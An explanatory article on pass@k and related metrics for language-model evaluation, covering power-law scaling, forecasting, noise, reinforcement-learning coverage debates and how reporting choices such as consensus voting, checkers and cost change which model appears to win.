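On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails drops quickly as attempts are added. If the success rate is 1%, every 69 further attempts halve that chance. Averages over benchmarks often improve much more slowly. In a 2024 study of repeated sampling, Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare, fell roughly as a power of *k*. With an exponent of one half, for instance, each halving of the remaining failures requires four times as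 many total attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the average can improve slowly even when every task improves fast. They used the earlier study's data, in which Pythia, a family of small language models, attempted 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, while the average followed a power law. The easy problems are soon solved, so after many attempts nearly all the failures come from the few problems with tiny success rates.

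The exponent depends on how common those very hard problems are. Suppose that for small *p* the density of tasks with success rate *p* is about $Cp^{b-1}$. For large *k*, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so the average failure rate is about

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here contributes only a constant. Roughly speaking, the tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts are those with success rates below 1/*k*, and their share shrinks like $k^{-b}$. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law, the success rates must be distributed in this way near zero.

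Three hypothetical benchmarks, each with a pass@1 of 0.5, show how much the spread of success rates across tasks affects pass@*k*. If every task has a success rate of 0.5, about 0.1% of tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9% after ten. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, 50% remain unsolved however many attempts it gets.

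A power law therefore requires many hard tasks but no impossible ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers the case of too few hard tasks. If the density of tasks falls towards zero fast enough as *p* does, the failure rate shrinks faster than any power of *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful answers it should refuse. One small Llama model was jailbroken on every prompt within the available attempts, and its curve, unlike those of the other models tested, didn't follow a power law.

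No finite benchmark can follow a power law for every *k*. One of the 128 problems is the hardest, and if the model can solve it at all, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially at that problem's rate. The power law describes only a range of *k*, so extending it beyond the data is risky.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples

Drawing thousands of samples per task takes a lot of compute, so people try to predict pass@k for *k* larger than the number of samples, *n*. They usually estimate pass@k for every *k* up to *n* and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and they differ in precision. The power law may also not yet hold at small *k*. Some of the fitted lines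 predicted pass rates above 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of success rates across tasks and calculating the curve from it. In simulations, their method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the line-fitting method's. But their method sorted success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier method, found that binning put too many tasks near zero and made the forecasts too low. Their replacement assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and fits it directly to the success counts. It also spends more of the sampling budget on the hardest tasks. On coding, mathematics and jailbreaking data with 10,000 real attempts per task, its forecasts were the closest to the measured values. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't clearly determine how much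 of the gain came from the new sample allocation.

These forecasts depend on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh prove that *n* samples per task determine pass@k only up to *k* = *n*, except in special cases, however many tasks there are. Suppose each task is sampled once and half the samples pass. Every task may have a success rate of 0.5, or half the tasks may be certain and half impossible. Both cases produce the same data, but pass@2 is 0.75 in the first and 0.50 in the second. More generally, if *p* is a task's success rate, the counts determine the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to $p^n$ across tasks, while pass@k at a larger *k* also depends on higher powers.

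To measure the resulting uncertainty, they calculated how precisely 16 samples on each of an unlimited number of tasks would determine the failure rate after 1,000 attempts, for four combinations of model and benchmark. The highest failure rate consistent with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in one combination and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. With 64 samples per task, the uncertainty almost disappeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved one of these problems 0.13% of the time and each of the others more than 20% of the time. Yet the beta fit still underestimated the remaining failures on GSM8K by a factor of at least 85.

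The share of tasks with no successes is enough to estimate a rough range for the failure rate after more attempts. If 20% of tasks have no successes in ten samples, then, ignoring sampling error, the failure rate after 100 attempts is between $0.2^{10}$ and 20%. The lower bound, which is practically zero, assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and the upper bound assumes that the unsolved tasks are impossible. An evaluator publishing a forecast could report this range with it.

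### How noisy the score is

When *k* is no larger than the number of samples *n*, the noise in the estimate depends on how close *k* is to *n*. When they are equal, there is only one set of *k* samples, so each task scores 0 or 1. For a task with a success rate of 0.2, the estimate of pass@5 has a standard deviation of 0.47 with five samples and 0.29 with ten. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest *k*.

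Some published pass@k scores are computed from few problems and few samples. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on turning 15 software requirements into logical formulas. They report pass@5 from five samples per requirement, so a chance success or failure on one requirement changes a model's score by 6.7 percentage points.

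Whether a larger *k* makes the estimate noisier depends on the task's success rate. For a single task with success rate *p* and *n* samples, Kazdan and colleagues give the variance as $p(1-p)/n$ at *k* = 1 and $(1-p)^n-(1-p)^{2n}$ at *k* = *n*. With ten samples and a success rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.13 for pass@1 and 0.31 for pass@10. With a success rate of 0.5, it is 0.16 for pass@1 and 0.03 for pass@10, because ten attempts almost always include a success. *MaP* (2025) recommends pass@k as a more stable measure than single-sample scoring, but it compares an estimate from many samples with the result of one. Averaging the same samples to estimate pass@1 would also reduce the noise.

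More samples can't remove all the uncertainty, because another set of tasks would have given a different result. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources. For the average success rate over *M* tasks with *n* samples each, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{n}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. With 100 tasks and one sample each, the standard error is about 0.05 for both model A and model B. With 100 samples each, it falls to 0.005 for A but stays at 0.05 for B, because repeating B's attempts reveals nothing new. That uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to know how the model will do on other tasks of the same kind. For its score on these 100 tasks, B's result is exact.

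*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests AI agents on business tasks. Its pass@1 results account for variation between tasks and between attempts at the same task by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its attempts. Treating the 20 attempts as 20 separate tasks would make the results look more certain than they are.

### Ranking models by average instead

Noise can also change the order of models, and Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that pass@k is a poor basis for ranking. They propose a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about each task's success rate and updates it with the results. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, *c* successes in *n* attempts give an estimate of

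$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

After ten failures in ten attempts, the method estimates a success rate of 1/12, not 0. It averages these estimates over the tasks and adds a credible interval, a range likely to contain the true average. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The method also handles partial credit.

They ran up to 20 models 80 times on each question in four mathematics competitions, treated the ranking from all 80 trials as correct, and measured how many trials it took to reach the same order. For 11 models on the HMMT competition, the Bayesian ranking settled after an average of 44.2 trials, compared with 69.5 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking didn't settle reliably within 80 trials, and with all 20 models it never settled in some runs on every competition.

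The paper proves that, with the starting assumption above, the Bayesian estimate always ranks models exactly as their plain average success rate does, so the improvement doesn't come from the Bayesian part. The experiment therefore compares pass@1 with pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. Since the "correct" ranking is also by average success rate, the experiment tests how well each measure predicts pass@1. If models A and B were in the comparison, a perfectly measured pass@2 would put A first, and that would count as an error.

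The results support using the average to measure how often a single attempt succeeds, but they don't show that pass@8 is unreliable for comparing models that will get eight attempts.

The intervals are useful because sampling can put two close models in the wrong order. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per question, the better model came out ahead only 84% of the time, and raising that to about 95% took 199 trials. On AIME 2025, models that the intervals couldn't separate shared a rank, which reduced 20 places to 11. The intervals account only for random variation in the answers to the test's own questions, so they are too narrow to use as a forecast for next year's competition.

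A different starting assumption can change the ranking. In another simulation, Hariri and colleagues used the results of an earlier version of each model as the starting assumption. This made the ranking more accurate when the new versions had few trials. With too much old data, the ranking became less accurate than one based on the plain average as new trials accumulated.

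## Whether pass@k at large k shows what a model can do

Researchers also use pass@k to study how training changes a language model. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each training problem several times, a checker marks every attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, the most common version, compares each mark with the average for that problem. RLVR usually makes a single attempt much more likely to succeed. Researchers disagree about what happens with hundreds of attempts, and whether the results show what a model can do.

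### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with RLVR to their base models, the same models before that training. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with *k* up to 128 on most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

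In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps added 3.2 points to pass@1 and took 4.4 points off pass@256.

Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR teaches no new reasoning. They think it makes the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and narrows the set of problems it can solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also checked two problems and found that the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions to them.

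Lower diversity explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. But a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every *k*.

Their own results contain exceptions to the pattern. They compared six RLVR algorithms, and at *k* = 256 all six slightly outperformed the base model on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Three also did so on the 821 test problems.

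### How far guessing gets

Solving a problem once in 1,024 attempts may take no skill. If a problem has 30 possible answers, someone who guesses uniformly is right 3.3% of the time. The chance of at least one correct guess in 100 is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{100} = 96.6\%$$

A model that always solved 90% of such problems and never solved the rest would score lower than the guesser at *k* = 100. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser would have a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

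Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They asked the base model to answer the AIME problems without reasoning, and removed those it got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same as before.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose requiring a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time. The uniform guesser has a Cover@τ of 100% for τ up to 3.3% and zero above that.

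If $G(\tau)$ stands for Cover@τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

To see why, take a task with success rate *p*. It counts towards $G(\tau)$ at every threshold up to *p*, so it contributes

$$\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau = 1-(1-p)^k$$

which is its own pass@k. The weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ form a Beta(1, *k*) distribution. At *k* = 1 they are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At *k* = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, where a rare success counts almost as much as a reliable one.

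Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five types of problem from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, and tested it on problems that differ systematically from the training problems. The KL-Cov method is meant to stop the outputs from becoming too predictable.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover at τ = 0.2 | Cover at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
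| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

GRPO roughly doubles pass@1 but increases the share of problems the model solves reliably elevenfold. The threshold τ can also change which training method looks best. On a separate set of integration problems, GRPO led KL-Cov by 66.0% to 62.0% at τ = 0.2, but KL-Cov led by 56.3% to 48.7% at τ = 0.8.

One type of OMEGA probability problem has only 30 different answers in its test set, and the base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On a harder version, the base model beat the trained models at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage had dropped sharply by the 2.5% threshold. If the harder version has about as many possible answers, the base model solved many of those problems no more often than blind guessing would.

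Cover@τ doesn't remove the crossover, though. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, so is its pass@k at every *k*. Therefore, if two models' pass@k curves really cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too. The base model is still ahead at low thresholds, and someone has to decide whether that matters. A 1% success rate could come from lucky guesses at a number or from a correct program that the model rarely writes, and a threshold of 0.8 excludes both.

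### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another way to deal with luck is to check the reasoning too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

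One AIME problem, for example, involves a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model's solution wrongly treated the rhombus as a square but still reached the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this as a success, but CoT-Pass@K doesn't.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead at every *k* on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The trained model had a less clear advantage on two easier sets and showed no improvement on Minerva.

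These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that checked every solution three times. Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and the trained model kept a high score on AIME even when all three checks had to pass. They also checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand but don't give an error rate. In most of their published examples, the judge found real mistakes in the base model's work, so the examples don't show how often the judge rejects sound reasoning.

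The judge's errors could favour either model. Suppose it accepts 5% of flawed solutions. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem by flawed reasoning 50 times, there is a 92% chance that at least one of those solutions passes a single check. That would help the base model if more of its correct answers come from flawed reasoning. But the judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, which could count against a base model that writes sound but brief solutions. Asking the judge three times reduces random mistakes but not a consistent bias towards longer solutions.

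Yue and colleagues manually checked solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. So even rare successes often included sound reasoning. The models were smaller than the one Wen and colleagues tested, and six problems are very few. Still, flawed reasoning probably inflates the base model's score on AIME without explaining the crossover everywhere.

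### Whether the curves really cross

A crossover on a graph may be due to chance. Because the points on a pass@k curve aren't independent, separate error bars at each *k* can't establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, calculated a confidence band for the whole curve of differences between two models on the same problems. A crossover counted only if the trained model was clearly ahead at one value of *k* and clearly behind at a larger one.

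Of nine public models that Yang tested at common output limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. All four fell behind their base models on the graph, but three of those losses could have been due to chance. The crossovers may still be there, because the losses are small and a test can miss them. For one of the nine pairs, Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss.

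The length limit on outputs also affects the result, because an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B stayed ahead of its base model at every *k*. With 16,000 it seemed to fall behind at larger *k*, and with 32,000 it clearly did. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's attempts but only 12.2% of the trained model's.

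Yang then ran a cleaner test with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 128 attempts per problem and 1,060 competition problems that don't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
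| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two models with 1.5 billion parameters met the standard for a crossover, and the two with 7 billion didn't.

A small overall loss can hide larger changes in both directions. DeepScaleR failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, but it solved 12 that the base model hadn't. The effect can also vary greatly between problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training, ProRL solved one in 105 of its attempts and the other in none. On the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL could no longer solve, RLVR had made one wrong answer the most common output, and each model typically gave it in more than half of its attempts.

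The base model's more varied answers give it more chances to be right by luck. In Yang's training runs, GRPO cut the average number of different answers in 256 attempts from 18.2 to about 4. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because Yang also trained a model to imitate written solutions, and it stayed ahead of the base model on 3,000 new problems at every *k* up to 4,096, even though this training cut the average to 8.6. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around *k* = 200 and were still behind by 10 to 17 problems at *k* = 4,096, although only one met the standard for a crossover.

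### Training that widens coverage

Several studies found that RLVR can add problems to the set a model solves. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on several kinds of task. On zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what they own, both models solved more than their base models even at large *k*. On AIME, the smaller model fell behind its base model as *k* grew, but the larger model stayed ahead throughout.

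In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Luck could account for some of these changes, since a model can fail 256 times at a problem it occasionally solves.

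They attribute the losses to too much training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a related effect, in which learning to solve some problems makes the model worse at others that it rarely solved at the start.

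When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. GRPO can't learn from such problems because every attempt's score equals the average. Their method instead gives each wrong attempt a fixed penalty, which shifts probability towards answers the model hasn't tried.

Hints are another way to learn from problems that are too hard. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, show the model the first half of a solution during training. They also train an adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the hint's effect, so that the model can later do without hints. They report average pass@8 gains of about 2% for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but eight attempts are too few to settle a dispute about results at hundreds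 of attempts.

These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the curves must cross if training lowers success on the hardest problems and there are enough problems with success rates close to zero. Otherwise they don't have to cross. Whether RLVR narrows coverage therefore depends on the training and the test problems. None of the experiments described here used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about today's largest models.

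### Training for pass@k itself

If pass@1 is the wrong goal, one can train for pass@k instead. For a problem with success rate *p*, a small improvement in *p* raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times as much. With *k* = 8, this factor is 7.5 when *p* is 1% and 0.06 when *p* is 50%, so training for pass@8 gives the harder problem about 120 times as much weight. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), the main aim is to keep the outputs diverse so that the model goes on finding new solutions. For tasks with graded scores, the equivalent is to train for oracle best-of-*n*.

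The extra weight can lower the success rate of single attempts. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% but lowers it on an easier one from 50% to 45%. Average pass@8 rises from 53.7% to 57.0%, while average pass@1 falls from 25.5% to 23.5%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an update raises pass@k while lowering pass@1.

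Chen and colleagues weight problems in a similar way, but they estimate *p* from eight attempts and allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. After this training, pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three sets of mathematics problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On all four sets, pass@1 was far above the base model's but slightly below GRPO's. Their scoring accepts a response if any of the answers it marks as final is right, which allows some guessing.

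In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also try to preserve coverage, by penalising wrong attempts more heavily and rewarding correct attempts most when they are rare. They report better pass@k at large *k* on five mathematics benchmarks.

### Tasks that are hard to guess

Guessing accounts for few successes when the answer is a program that has to pass many tests. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in programming as in mathematics, with the trained model ahead at small k and the base model overtaking it as k grows. Of the 51 problems for which they list each model's results, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model didn't. A net loss of three problems is weak evidence on its own.

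Yang tested DeepScaleR and ProRL against their base model on 542 programming problems. Both had higher pass@1 and showed no clear loss for *k* up to 64. When Yang lowered the output limit to 2,000 tokens, both fell below the base model at every *k*, but the limit cut off 61% to 82% of their attempts and only 50% of the base model's. These results and those from the zebra puzzles, whose full solutions are also hard to guess, support the claim that RLVR raises pass@1 on tasks where luck plays little part. They don't show that RLVR generally reduces how many of these tasks a model can solve.

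Rare successes are useful when there is a reliable checker, and they can also help with further training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight GRPO attempts has about an 8% chance of including at least one success, compared with 0.08% if the success rate is 0.01%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that many attempts are most valuable on problems whose correct solutions are rare, and that RLVR can lead a model away from those solutions. Pass@k at large *k* can therefore help in choosing a model to train further.

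## How reporting choices change which generator wins

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced its Grok 3 models with a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, that year's edition of the American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o3-mini had 86.6%, but under different conditions. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labels the higher score "cons@64", short for consensus. The model answers each question 64 times, and only its most common answer counts. OpenAI's model had one attempt per question. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* also gives xAI's scores for single attempts:

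| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | – |

With one attempt each, OpenAI's model beats both of xAI's Grok models, but both Grok models win if they get 64 attempts and OpenAI's gets one. The smaller Grok model leads the larger by 4.7 points on single attempts but trails it by 2.5 points on the vote over 64 attempts. AIME has only 30 questions, so the lead of 93.3% over 86.6% amounts to two questions.

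An OpenAI employee objected in public, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had followed OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had published consensus scores, but according to Data Phoenix, it used them to show that o3-mini with one attempt beat the older o1 with 64. A win is more convincing when the extra attempts go to the rival rather than to one's own model.

Still, a user could have had that 93.3% accuracy by paying for 64 answers and taking a vote, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The comparison left out o3-mini's score under the same vote and the cost of each score.

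### Right answers that nobody picks

Pass@64 is a more generous measure than a vote, because one right answer among the 64 is enough. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how large the gap can be. They used a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to draw 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They tried three ways of choosing one answer: a majority vote, the solution that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The last column shows whichever method improved most.

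| Answers per problem | At least one is right | The selected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

With 10,000 answers, the model solved 126 of the 128 problems at least once, but the selection method chose a correct answer for only 53. All three methods levelled off at around 100 answers.

Voting can choose a wrong answer even when the samples include the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The chance of at least one right answer in 64 samples is 96%, yet the wrong answer nearly always wins the vote, and more samples make that outcome more certain. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common one. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare right answer,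 but every additional sample is another chance to produce a wrong solution that the reward model scores too highly.

Brown and colleagues checked whether a better selector would have sound solutions to find. They read 105 solutions to GSM8K school maths problems that reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. The selectors of the time therefore failed to recognise many good solutions.

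These are old results from a weak model, and voting can do much better. It added 16 points to Grok 3's score in 2025, presumably because the right answer was already the most common one on nearly every question. Later that year, xAI released Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on a question. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that on this test of expert-level questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools, and Heavy scored 44.4%. Users get both gains, because the systems arrive at their answers without seeing the key. Measuring how far selection still falls short of the best available answer would also require the oracle score.

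Confusing oracle and selected scores can reverse a comparison. Brown and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, and they compared the 56% with the best published single-attempt result, 43%. But they used the same unit tests to pick out the successful fixes and to grade them. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet, and choosing one of the 250 attempts at random would succeed about 15.9% of the time, which is well below 43%.

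### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Programmers often have some tests, and a system can keep generating programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when those tests are incomplete. They selected programs using the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, then checked whether the selected programs were correct using much larger test suites. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

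Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. If a weak model's passing programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues found this for several models compared with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

On any one task, the chance that a passing program is wrong stays the same however many failures came before it. Across a whole test, however, a passing program is more likely to be wrong the more failures came before it. In an invented example, the system stops at the first program that passes. On half of the tasks, each attempt has an 80% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing. On the harder half, these chances are 1% and 3%.

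| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing program | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 40.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 50.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 53.6% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 61.7% | 37.5% |

After three attempts, nearly all the easy tasks are done, and most new passes come from hard tasks, where three in four passing programs are wrong. An evaluator who grades with the same tests would see only the first column and report 99.2%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, three attempts is the best limit, even if computing is free.

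Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero, so the model was not worth using. False passes rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and they couldn't explain why. Their problems were short, with tests written by people, so the numbers may not apply to the long tasks that coding agents now handle. A limit still applies wherever a checker accepts some wrong answers.

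Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran the official solutions to 122 programming contest problems through the problems' own tests, and for 35 problems at least one supposedly correct solution failed. For example, some problems allow several outputs but their tests accept only one, which is the same problem as scoring against a single reference. With many attempts, a model may eventually produce the accepted output by chance.

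### Equal attempts at unequal prices

Giving every model one attempt sounds fair, but an attempt by one model may cost twenty times as much as an attempt by another. Brown and colleagues compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with all three models using the same software to read and edit the code:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
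| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

DeepSeek's model comes last with one attempt each but first with five, at less than a third of the price of either rival. However, its lead over Claude is only about nine bugs out of 300 and depends on using the tests to choose among the five fixes.

The 56% result looks less impressive when its cost is considered. At $0.0072 per attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per bug, enough for ten attempts by Claude. A comparison at equal cost would therefore require Claude's score with ten attempts.

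The smaller model doesn't always win when both models get the same amount of computation. When Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 this way, the small one solved more problems on MATH, GSM8K and a set of formal proofs, but the large one almost always did better on programming contest problems. A rough count of computation also leaves out the savings from processing many samples for one prompt together, which can make 100 samples cost less than 100 separate requests.

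### Near-duplicates and mismatched temperatures

Under best-of-ten scoring, ten captions that differ only in punctuation have little advantage over one. In the caption experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, the highest best-of-ten score, 0.288, came from generating 100 captions with beam search and keeping ten dissimilar ones. Keeping the ten most probable of the 100 instead gave a score of 0.279, lower than all five methods that searched for only ten captions.

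Both results count as best-of-ten, but each required generating 100 captions. A report should therefore state how many outputs the generator produced and how many the evaluator scored. Removing duplicates is legitimate if users would get the same filtered list, but the rule has to be the same for every generator. Pass@k assumes independent draws, including repeats, so comparing it with the success rate of a list without repeats is unfair.

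The choice of temperature can also change which system wins. In the spoken-caption experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the best temperature was 0.1 for one caption and 0.4 for ten. Someone who tuned the system on single captions would report 0.193 for ten captions instead of 0.207. A rival scoring 0.200 would then seem better, even though it would lose to the same system at temperature 0.4. In the break-in call example, tuning on single samples would turn Faithful into Fixed and lower its best-of-ten score from 0.97 to 0.50.

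A higher temperature isn't always better when generators get more attempts, though. Ippolito and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.7 beat a temperature of 1 even when they scored the best of ten samples. The safest method is to tune each generator separately for each *k*, on problems outside the test.

### Benchmarks that fix the attempts

Some benchmark owners set the number of attempts themselves. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the system may submit two answers for each new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, says it allows two because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, and because a second answer protects against unintended ambiguity or mistakes in the data.

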